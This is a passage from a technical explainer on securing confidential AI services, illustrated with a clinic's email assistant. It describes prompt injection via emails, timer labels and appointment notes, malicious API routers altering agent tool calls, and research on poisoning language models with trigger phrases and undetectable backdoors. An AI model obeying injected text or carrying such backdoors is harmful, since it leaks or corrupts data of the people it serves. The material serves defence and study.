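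Apple, which built one of the most elaborate confidential AI services, treats prompt injection as a separate problem from confidentiality. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) describes Private Cloud Compute as the way to control who can see user data. To defend against prompt injection, Apple's engineers limit what the model can do and treat untrusted content as data rather than instructions.

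Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers from the same conference, gives more detailed advice. It tells developers to list every source of text that an outsider could have written, then every action that could lose money, leak data or destroy something. At the clinic, the first list would include patients' emails and pharmacies' replies, and the second would include sending messages and changing records. Crosley draws attention to a less obvious risk in the talk. If a tool that sets timers lets them have labels, an attacker can store hostile text in a label for the assistant to read later. An attacker could do the same with a note attached to an appointment.

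Apple recommends starting with safeguards that always behave the same way, because developers can check what they guarantee. Its software lets developers require a check to pass before each use of a tool. The check can ask the user to confirm a payment or require the phone to be unlocked. Developers can also remove sensitive details before the model sees them, so that it cannot leak them. Apple recommends spotlighting only as an addition, because an attacker might write text that defeats it. Apple describes prompt injection as an open research problem.

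Confirmation would have stopped the theft at the clinic if staff had checked the address before approving the message. It works less well if staff get forty requests in a morning and start approving everything. Each request should also show the actual recipient and attachments, taken from the tool call, because a description written by the model could be as misleading as the hostile email.

David C highlights a simpler rule that Willison and another programmer worked out in an online discussion: when a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading Maria's email could then open only Maria's record. If the clinic has 10,000 patients, the most an attacker could steal with one hostile email falls from 10,000 records to one, or to none if the email comes from an unknown address. Nor could the assistant order a prescription from a pharmacy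 on the basis of an email alone. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

David C also advises logging enough to spot an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, because attackers usually need several attempts. If the service deletes every request, the clinic would have to keep and protect that log itself.

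## Endpoints, intermediaries and whoever holds the keys

An attacker who gets into the clinic's own computer can read patients' emails and the assistant's replies without having to trick the assistant. Staff read both on that computer, so both have to be there in plaintext. The login to the AI service is there too.

| Secret or power | Who has it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Session token, which keeps a user logged in | The clinic's browser | Use the account as a member of staff and read any saved conversations |
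| API key, a long password that a program sends with each request | The clinic's software | Send requests at the clinic's expense |
| Secret key for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) | The clinic's device | Decrypt every request and reply encrypted under that key |
| TLS session keys | Both ends of each connection, including any router in between | Read and change whatever crosses that connection |
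| Key to the model's weights | The key server | Decrypt a stolen copy of the weights |
| Power to build the approved software | The build system and the people who run it | Run hostile code inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) |

Attackers with physical access can also extract the keys that sign attestation reports, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

### What other programs on the device can read

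Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than 6 million users, was marketed as a privacy tool. Koi, a security firm, found that it targeted users' conversations on ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which requires a manual review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that an update on 9 July 2025 added the harvesting, and browsers usually install such updates automatically. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* reports that eight extensions, with more than eight million users in total, harvested chats, and that the collection continued even with the VPN switched off.

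The extension ran inside the browser, which had already decrypted the replies to display them, so it did not have to break TLS. It would have worked just as well against a chatbot running in a TEE.

Recall, Microsoft's screenshot archive, has a similar weakness even though it now encrypts what it stores. An early version left sensitive information in unsecured text files, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*. Microsoft then redesigned Recall so that users have to switch it on and unlock it with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. TechSpot reports that Recall also uses an enclave, an isolated region of memory that serves much the same purpose as a TEE.

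In March 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that copies data out of the redesigned version of Recall without attacking its encryption. When the user unlocks Recall, the decrypted screenshots go to AIXHost.exe, the program that displays them. Voss, a blogger, explains that this program runs outside the enclave, with an ordinary user's privileges. Hagenah's tool inserts its own code into AIXHost.exe, waits for the user to unlock Recall, and copies the screenshots and the text found in them. It does not need administrator rights. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* reports Hagenah's view that the encrypted store is secure but the delivery of data from it is not.

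Microsoft regards this as expected behaviour, not a vulnerability, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*. That is partly fair, since malware running as the user could take its own screenshots. But those screenshots would show only what the user did after the infection, while Recall also gives the attacker an archive of what the user did before it.

### Stolen sessions and API keys

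An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens and other secrets from a computer, usually for sale. A website issues a session token after a user logs in, and the browser sends it with every request. Anyone who sends a copy is logged in as that user, without a password or a second check. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* reports that thieves are turning to these tokens because better login checks have made stolen passwords less useful.

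Okta, a company that sells login security, analysed a collection of stolen data that criminals released free on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid service. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a computer game with an infostealer hidden in it. The collection held 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, of which 164 had not expired. It also held 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can use an encrypted token without being able to read it, because the service accepts the token as it is.

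These counts probably overstate how many accounts a thief could enter. Okta used expiry dates to judge whether the session tokens were still valid, but a service can cancel a token early. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale in 2025, but none of those posted still worked. Okta did find 24 API keys that were still valid.

An API key usually does not give access to saved conversations, but losing one can be expensive. Okta mentions one organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) leaked an OpenAI key to see what would happen to it. Users of the leaked key generated 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4.

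AI agents add to what an infostealer can find on a computer. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) describes the theft of configuration files, keys and memory logs from a popular AI assistant. If the clinic's assistant kept similar logs on a laptop, those logs could contain details of many patients' emails.

The usual defence is to limit how long stolen credentials work. Many of the tokens Okta examined lasted minutes or an hour. But software often uses a longer-lived "refresh token" to get new ones, and malware can steal that too. The clinic can also cap spending on an API key and restrict its use to the clinic's own network addresses.

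A stronger defence ties the session to the device. With device-bound session credentials, the browser has to prove that it holds a private key that stays on the user's computer, preferably in a security chip. A copied token is then useless on another machine. Chrome 145 for Windows supports this, but each website has to add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. Device binding also does not stop malware from using the session on the infected computer. A security chip can prevent a thief from copying the key, but it usually cannot distinguish the user's requests to use the key from those made by malware.

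### The same theft under FHE

Under FHE the secret key stays on the clinic's device, so a thief has to look for it there. In the earlier toy scheme, the key was 7 and arithmetic was modulo 101. The clinic sent the pairs (30, 59) and (12, 86), which encrypted a 1 and a 0.

Suppose the cloud provider kept both pairs, and a thief later copied the secret key, 7, from the clinic's laptop and sold it to someone at the provider. The buyer computes 59 − 7 × 30 = −151, which is 51 modulo 101. That is close to 50, so the bit is 1. The second pair gives 86 − 7 × 12 = 2, which is close to 0, so the bit is 0. The same subtraction decrypts everything else the clinic has sent or received under that key.

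Malware on the laptop could read new emails without the key. With the key, an attacker could also decrypt old emails, including any that the clinic has since deleted, and the key would still work after the clinic removed the malware. Modern TLS limits this damage by using new keys for each connection and discarding them afterwards. Changing keys is harder under FHE because the server often needs large extra keys, derived from the secret key, to process ciphertexts. Clients therefore tend to keep the same secret key for a long time.

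The clinic could change its key every month, so that a stolen key would expose at most a month of emails. It would have to upload the extra keys again each time, and data encrypted under the old key could not be combined with data encrypted under the new one unless someone converted it.

### Routers that read what they forward

Many companies reach AI models through a router, also called a gateway or relay. It offers models from several providers through one address and one bill. If the clinic used one, a request would travel like this:

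1. The clinic's software opens a TLS connection to the router and sends the patient's email.
2. The router decrypts the email and chooses one of its own accounts with a model provider.
3. The router opens a second TLS connection, to the provider, and sends the email on.
4. The provider's reply returns to the router, which decrypts it, records how many tokens to charge for, and encrypts it again for the clinic.

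The connections on either side of the router are properly encrypted, but the router itself has the email and the reply in plaintext. Even if the provider runs its model in a TEE, the router still has this access unless the clinic itself checks the attestation and encrypts the email to the key held inside the TEE. If the router does the check instead, the protected channel starts at the router.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious router can search requests for passwords or change the model's instructions to a tool. When the assistant asks its email tool to write to a pharmacy, the router could substitute another address. With a coding agent, it could alter one letter in the name of a software package, so that the agent installs an attacker's package. The router can also wait for a particular tool or keyword before doing any of this, which makes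 it hard to detect. Liu and colleagues report that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the model and the customer, so nothing in the altered reply reveals the change.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought mostly through online marketplaces, and 400 free ones. Nine of the 428 (about 2%) injected malicious code, and two routers waited for particular conditions before attacking. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a test wallet. The rate of code injection may be lower among the services that large companies use, because the tested routers came from online shops and public communities.

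*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 responses, an average of 167 per relay. If a relay altered one response in 1,000 at random, there would be only about a 15% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁷) that a sample of 167 included an altered one. A relay that attacked only when an agent was using real credentials would probably have escaped the test, because the researchers sent simple requests without real credentials. They warn that their results cannot be combined with those from agent-based tests.

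The researchers did find that four relays returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, though none did so in a repeat test. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the relay added to the prompt, or just different accounting, and customers cannot tell which from the bill.

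According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), router attacks are particularly effective when an agent acts without asking for approval. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 401 of the coding sessions that reached weakly protected decoys were already running this way, and the decoys also received 99 credentials. The researchers use these results to show how an honest-looking router can expose its customers through weak links further along the route.

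### When an honest router is compromised

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source router that a company can run on its own machines. Doing so removes the outside intermediary, but the company then has to protect the software. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. These versions searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

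LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because that image specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the latest ones.

A separate flaw exposed the credentials that LiteLLM stores for its users. The code that checked a caller's API key was open to SQL injection, so an attacker with no account could send a specially written "key" and read the database, including the credentials for model providers. Version 1.83.7 fixed this with a parameterised query. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* lists every version from 1.81.16 until that fix as vulnerable, including 1.83.0, which LiteLLM had released as a safe version after the March attack.

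ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites a report that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure. OffSeq's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* found no confirmed abuse of stolen credentials.

### Putting the router in a TEE

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the requests and replies passing through it. Only the code that handles this traffic, just 851 lines, runs inside a TEE. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside. The client's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, and the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that the researchers tried and added about six milliseconds to each request.

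A short program is easier to inspect. The researchers planted ten security flaws in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

AEGIS still reveals the length and timing of messages, and its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the TEE. It also assumes that the model provider, which receives the request in plaintext, is honest. To keep the trusted program small, AEGIS does not convert messages between providers' formats, so a client must send each request in the format the receiving provider expects.

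Wu and colleagues recommend that the customer's own software enforce tool permissions, a simpler measure that works with any router. If the clinic has disabled its messaging tool for a request, its software should refuse to send a message, whatever reply comes back. This would not catch a changed recipient when the tool is allowed, so the software would also need to check addresses.

### Who can edit the key-release policy

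Like the clinic, the model company has to trust whoever can use its keys. Anyone who can edit the key server's release policy can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example on Amazon's cloud. An attacker steals the login of the model company's administrator, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the policy to get permission to decrypt, without having to break into a TEE or forge an attestation report.

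A hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, can stop an attacker from copying the key. But an attacker who gains access that the device's policy permits can still use it to decrypt data.

Requiring two people to approve every policy change is a better defence, since one stolen login is no longer enough to make a change. But it only works if no administrator can switch off the requirement alone and the second person reads each change carefully. An attacker might describe a new permission as temporary access for testing, and a busy colleague might approve it.

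A cloud provider that runs the key server can also evade the rule if it can bypass the server's software. The model company can run its own key server elsewhere, but it then has to protect the keys and write code that checks attestation correctly. If that code accepts bad signatures, an attacker can replace the approved program with a hostile one. Moving the key server inside a TEE, as RAND's top two security levels effectively require, is difficult partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage. In those TEEs, the server might have to keep the key in memory and never shut down.

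For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging each decryption and keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. An attacker who changed the policy at night would have to wait for the server to come online. The log might reveal the theft, though possibly only after the attacker had copied the weights.

### Debug mode and retired software

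Developers sometimes run a TEE in debug mode to inspect the program while it runs, but the host can then inspect it too. If the key server releases a real key to a TEE in this mode, an attacker can probably extract the weights. Attestation can show that debug mode is on, but the key server's policy has to reject it.

Old software causes a less obvious problem. Suppose version 1 of the model company's software has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. The company fixes it in version 2 and adds the new version's hash to the key server's approved list, but forgets to remove the old one. An attacker who controls a host starts version 1. The hardware correctly reports which version is running, the key server finds its hash on the list and releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to take it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". Unlike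 the forged AMD reports, which hid old firmware, this attack uses a genuine report.

The company can prevent this by revoking version 1, which means removing its hash from the policy. The clinic's software needs the same update, or it may still encrypt patients' emails to a server running version 1. Revocation can be disruptive, because any machine still using the old version cannot load the weights when it restarts, so a company may be tempted to leave the old hash in place for a few weeks.

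Revocation also cannot take back a key that the server has already released. The company can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but a thief may have kept a copy encrypted under the old one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat even the theft of encrypted weights as a risk, because someone may steal the key or break the encryption years later.

### Hostile code with a valid hash

A compromised build system puts hostile code inside the TEE without breaking attestation. The build system turns source code into the image that runs in the TEE, and the company adds the image's hash to its policy. If an attacker inserts hostile code before the company computes the hash, attestation will approve the hostile version.

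In the LiteLLM attack, a company that built its image during those 40 minutes and fetched the latest version of LiteLLM would have sealed the malicious code inside its own TEE. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on which network paths the software may use, which would make it harder to send stolen data out. But code inside the TEE could still try to pass secrets to the host through an approved connection.

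Reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source code and compares the results byte for byte, can reveal this kind of tampering. If an attacker has compromised only one build system, the hashes differ. In LiteLLM's case the public source code was clean and only the uploaded packages were malicious, so comparing them with a fresh build would have exposed the tampering.

Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Even then, the comparison does not reveal the problem if an attacker has changed the source code through a developer's laptop, or if both parties use the same compromised compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the components the program needs, and checking the build tools. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building Intel SGX enclaves had been downloaded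 from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

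## Whether a hidden computation can be checked

The clinic can compare builds to check which program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) it has no program to compare. The correctness identity holds for whatever function the server runs, so if the server substitutes a model that needs less compute, the clinic decrypts that model's answer and sees no sign of the change.

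### Turning a 5 into an 8

In the toy scheme from earlier sections, the key is 7, arithmetic is modulo 101, and the clinic multiplies each number by 10 before encrypting it. To encrypt a dose of 5 mg, the clinic picks the random number 20 and noise of 1. It then computes 7 × 20 + 50 + 1 = 191, which is 90 modulo 101, and sends (20, 90).

The server adds 30 to the second number, which gives 120, or 19 modulo 101, and returns (20, 19). The clinic computes 19 − 140 = −121, which is 81 modulo 101, rounds this to 80 and reads 8 mg. The server changed the result without the key and without learning that the dose was 5. To make the answer 8 whatever the dose, it could return (0, 80), which decrypts to 80 under any key.

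Cryptographers call this property malleability, and FHE needs it. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) lists the same rule among the basic operations of CKKS, the scheme for encrypting decimals. Adding a plain number to a ciphertext adds it to the hidden number. The encryption between a processor and a GPU attaches a tag that exposes any change, but an FHE ciphertext can't carry one because computing on a ciphertext changes it.

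Even random damage to an encrypted input can ruin the result, and whoever causes it learns nothing about the input. Santriaji, Algary and colleagues (2023), in *Work in Progress*, flipped single bits in the encrypted input of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell to between 0 and 40%. On a larger network that sorts photographs into ten classes, one flipped bit reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing.

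A provider is more likely to cheat to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists some ways: using a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text can't detect any of these if the provider does it rarely enough.

### The Silver Platter attack

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes how a dishonest server can also leak the model. A client and a model company use a rented server that neither wants to trust with its secrets. The client encrypts its data under its own key, and the company encrypts its weights under another. The server computes on both, and decrypting the result requires both keys. The company applies its key first, then the client applies its own and reads the answer.

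In the attack, the client and the server collude. The server returns the encrypted weights in place of the answer. The company can't check what it is helping to decrypt, because an honest client's answer is private, so it applies its key as usual. The client then completes the decryption and reads the exact weights. If the weights fill several ciphertexts, the client and server repeat the process for each one. The client therefore doesn't have to work the model out from its answers, as a customer who follows the rules would.

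The proposed defence uses the fact that one ciphertext can hold a list of numbers, each in its own slot. The company hides a few test inputs of its own among the client's data and gives the server a random function to run on them. It releases the final answer only if the client can report the right test results. If there are d slots for the client and m for tests, the chance of stealing k weights without disturbing a test is at most

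(d / (d + m))ᵏ

apart from the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography itself. With two test slots out of 1,024, the chance of stealing all 32,768 weights of a small model is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. The chance of stealing ten of them is still 98%. Sperling and Kulkarni calculated their probabilities and did not run an experiment. The check also can't tell whether the client or the server cheated, and it does not yet support functions that move numbers between slots, which some ways of multiplying matrices require.

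### How a server can pass hidden tests

These probabilities assume that the server can't treat test slots differently from the others. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) breaks three other schemes that hide tests among encrypted data, which shows that this kind of assumption can fail.

One of them, replication encoding, fills half the slots with copies of the client's number and the rest with test values. Suppose the client's number is 5, the test values are 9 and 4, and the function is 3x + 2.

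| | Slot 1 (test) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Honest result, 3x + 2 | 29 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Result the server prefers, 10x | 90 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| What the server returns | 29 | 50 | 50 | 14 |

The client checks that slots 1 and 4 hold 29 and 14, and that slots 2 and 3 agree. The server can't see which slots match, but it can compare them under encryption, which produces an encrypted list, (0, 1, 1, 0), marking the repeated values. It multiplies its preferred results by this list, multiplies the honest results by the opposite list, (1, 0, 0, 1), and adds the two. The result passes all the client's checks, though the server never learns which slots were tests.

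Another scheme, polynomial encoding, places the client's number and a test value on a line. The number is at Y = 0, and the test value is at a secret point, Y = α. Let F be the honest result, which is now a polynomial in Y, and G a forged one. If arithmetic is modulo 101, the server returns

H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) − G(Y)) × Y¹⁰⁰

Any number from 1 to 100, raised to the power 100, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. H therefore equals F at the secret point α, so the test passes without the server needing to know α. The client then accepts the forged answer, because H equals G at zero.

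Both attacks succeed every time if the scheme allows enough computation on ciphertext. For the third scheme, vADDG, the designers aimed for a forgery chance of one in 2⁸⁰, and Cheon and Jang achieved about one in a thousand. They also considered a version of replication encoding with several secret keys, which prevents the comparison. With 64 slots, a forgery would still succeed more than 1% of the time. Those odds might deter a company that would lose its business if a client caught it once, but they would not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

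A more rigorous method is to have the server prove that it carried out every FHE operation correctly. Cheon and Jang call this highly inefficient, because FHE includes steps that proof systems handle badly. Other researchers build the proof inside the encrypted computation and claim a speed-up of about 10,000 times. With their method, the client can check the proof only after decrypting, which is too late to stop a server from sending malformed ciphertexts to learn the key from the client's reactions.

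### Clients who break the rules

Many protocols for secure multi-party computation (MPC) assume that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow every step and at most try to learn something from the messages they receive. This assumption is more plausible for a server, whose owner has a reputation, than for thousands of clients who may be anonymous.

Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2021) showed in *MUSE* what a client can gain by cheating. In the protocols they attacked, the client and server hold shares of each layer's output. A non-linear step separates the layers, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so hides information about the previous layer.

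Suppose a layer's output is −3, which ReLU should turn into 0. A cheating client adds 10 to its own share, so the two shares add up to 7, and ReLU leaves 7 unchanged. The client then subtracts 10 from its share of the result to get −3 again. If it does this at every ReLU, the non-linear steps have no effect and the network becomes a set of linear equations, like the urgency model that a customer copied in three queries. The attack recovered exact weights with 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only a model's answers.

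Message authentication codes (MACs) can detect when a client alters a shared value. The server picks a secret number, say 13, and gives every shared value a tag equal to 13 times the value, modulo 101. The value 5 then has the tag 65. A client that raises the 5 to 15 must also raise the tag by 13 × 10 = 130, which is 29 modulo 101. The client doesn't know the 13, so it has to guess the 29. Real protocols use numbers so large that a guess has almost no chance of being right.

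The tags normally double the work in the linear layers. CRISP avoids much of this extra work by storing the value and its tag as the two parts of one complex number, so a single multiplication updates both. At the end, the server combines all the checks into one random sum and hands over its last share of the answer only if the sum is zero.

Fang and colleagues tested CRISP on a seven-layer network that classifies small photographs. The network's accuracy fell from 81.61% to 81.56%. Each answer took 22.44 seconds and 136 MB of traffic, after a preparation phase of 16.37 seconds and 78 MB. SIMC, an earlier defence, took 34.51 seconds and 2,244 MB per answer, not counting preparation. But a network this small runs almost instantly without encryption, and language models are much larger.

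CRISP assumes that the server follows the rules. The server chooses both the weights and the secret number behind the tags, so if it ran a worse model, every tag would still be correct. The defence only protects the model company from the clinic. *Fusion* lets the client check the server by mixing questions with known answers among its real ones. A server that can't tell them apart risks getting a test question wrong whenever it uses the worse model. The client needs enough test questions, and a server that cheats only occasionally may still escape detection.

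### Poisoned contributions inside an encrypted sum

Encryption can also hide an attack on training. In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one computes how its data would change the model's weights and sends only that update to a server. Since an update can reveal something about the patients whose data produced it, many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server therefore can't inspect individual updates for signs of an attack.

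Suppose clinics A, B and C want to change one weight by 2, 3 and 40, and the 40 comes from an attacker. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one clinic adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers are 30 for A and B, 45 for A and C, and 12 for B and C.

| Clinic | Update | What it sends, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 30 + 45 = 77 |
| B | 3 | 3 − 30 + 12 = −15, or 86 |
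| C (the attacker) | 40 | 40 − 45 − 12 = −17, or 84 |

The server adds 77, 86 and 84 to get 247, which is 45 modulo 101. This is the correct sum, and the average change is 15. A server that saw 2, 3 and 40 could have rejected 40 as an outlier, but 84 does not stand out from 77 and 86. The attacker chose 40 because an average of 15 requires a sum of 45, and the honest clinics would probably contribute about 5.

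Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this scaling trick in experiments published in 2020. An attacker who took part in a single round could make the shared model reach 100% accuracy on a hidden task, such as giving a chosen label to cars with a particular feature. In a simulated group of 80,000 participants training a model to predict the next word, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the hidden task work half the time. An attacker who planted bad training data without scaling the updates needed to control 400 participants for the same result. The researchers pointed out that secure aggregation prevents the server from looking for such updates.

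Participants can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each encrypted update, which lets the server verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RoFL, a system that Hidde Lycklama, Lukas Burkhalter and colleagues presented in 2023, uses such proofs to limit the size of updates. With a limit of 5, the server would reject the attacker's 40 without learning what any clinic had sent. The attacker could still send 5 in every round, so a size limit slows poisoning but doesn't show that an update is honest.

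Language models are open to a simpler form of poisoning, because developers train them on documents that anyone can publish. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Using only 100 poisoned documents did not reliably produce the same effect.

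The result undermines the idea that a bigger training set makes poisoned documents less effective. It does not show that 250 documents could teach an assistant to send patients' records to a stranger, because gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Training inside a TEE would not prevent this kind of attack, since the hardware would process the poisoned documents like any others.

### Attesting to a backdoored model

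A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Suppose someone has poisoned the clinic's model so that an unusual phrase in an email makes it write 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The model company, unaware of this, tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong, and records a hash of the weights. Whenever the clinic connects, attestation correctly confirms that the TEE has loaded weights with this hash, but the model it is running still has the backdoor.

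The hash stops a cloud provider from swapping in a backdoored model later, unless the provider can forge attestation. But somebody still has to judge the original model, and testing may not be enough. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently find by querying the model.

Proofs of training aim to show how a model was trained. For a test on 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Fixing the weights cryptographically beforehand took about two more minutes per billion parameters. Even a complete proof that a model was trained on a particular set of documents would not identify the 250 bad ones.

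### Proving which model gave the answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let the clinic check the model's computation without trusting the server or its chips. The model company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that binds it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given prompt.

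Such proofs can work because checking a calculation may be much easier than doing it. Suppose a server claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [2 0; 1 5] = [4 10; 10 20]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The checker picks a random list, say (1, 2). Multiplying it by the second matrix gives (2, 11), and multiplying that by the first gives (24, 50). Multiplying (1, 2) by the claimed answer also gives (24, 50), so the claim passes. If the server had written 21 instead of 20, the last result would have been (24, 52). With matrices of 5,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying them takes 125 billion multiplications, and this check takes 75 million. Proof systems for language models extend the idea of testing equations at random points to the whole computation, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

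Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) considered such proofs impractical for production, but they have since become much faster to produce. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system for open models and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2, a much older model, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. The hardware and the statements proved differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the progress.

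| Reported by | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | Llama-2-7B, with a general-purpose compiler | One token | About 2,646 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | One inference | 388.3 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 in three sizes | 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
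| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters), with FlashProve | 1,024 tokens per request | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, 24 requests at a time |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so proofs for the clinic's forty morning emails would cost about $2.56. Each proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so if a company used them for a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

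FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB. According to Solberg, each proof checks one token under the default settings, and FlashProve does not check the random choices that models usually make between likely words. Solberg is describing a rival system, but also names its advantages.

Both systems' proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the software or the number of requests a GPU handles together. A proof needs one exact answer, so the developers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's most likely token 86.3% of the time. A provider that wants to offer proofs has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

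Song proposes checking the original calculations instead, by proving a random sample of them and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 6.6 times as many samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another method that needs little computation, in which the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. The client can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but it also receives the weights on that path, and checking a single path can miss errors elsewhere.

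A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but not that the answer is true or that the model is safe. If a backdoored model writes 50 mg, its answer can still come with a valid proof. The proof also does not hide the email from the server, which needs the plaintext to run the model. If the clinic asked for a proof from a server running inside a TEE, someone who broke the TEE could read the clinic's emails but could not pass off another model's answer as the committed model's.

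## How engineers weigh confidentiality against integrity and availability

A small clinic can't afford every defence, so it has to choose by working out which failures would do the most harm and which are likely to happen.

### Rating the three goals separately

Under the US federal standard by Ross and Swanson, agencies rate each kind of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A rating is low if a failure would have a limited effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, such as death or life-threatening injury.

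One example is a power plant that supplies a military base. Nobody is harmed if the plant's sensor readings leak, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so the readings rate high for integrity and availability. The same computer system holds routine paperwork that rates low on all three goals. For each goal, a system takes the highest rating of anything it holds, so this one starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because details of how the system works could also leak.

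The clinic might rate its own information like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Appointments | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Emails and medical histories | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Doses and prescriptions | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| The whole system | High | High | Moderate |

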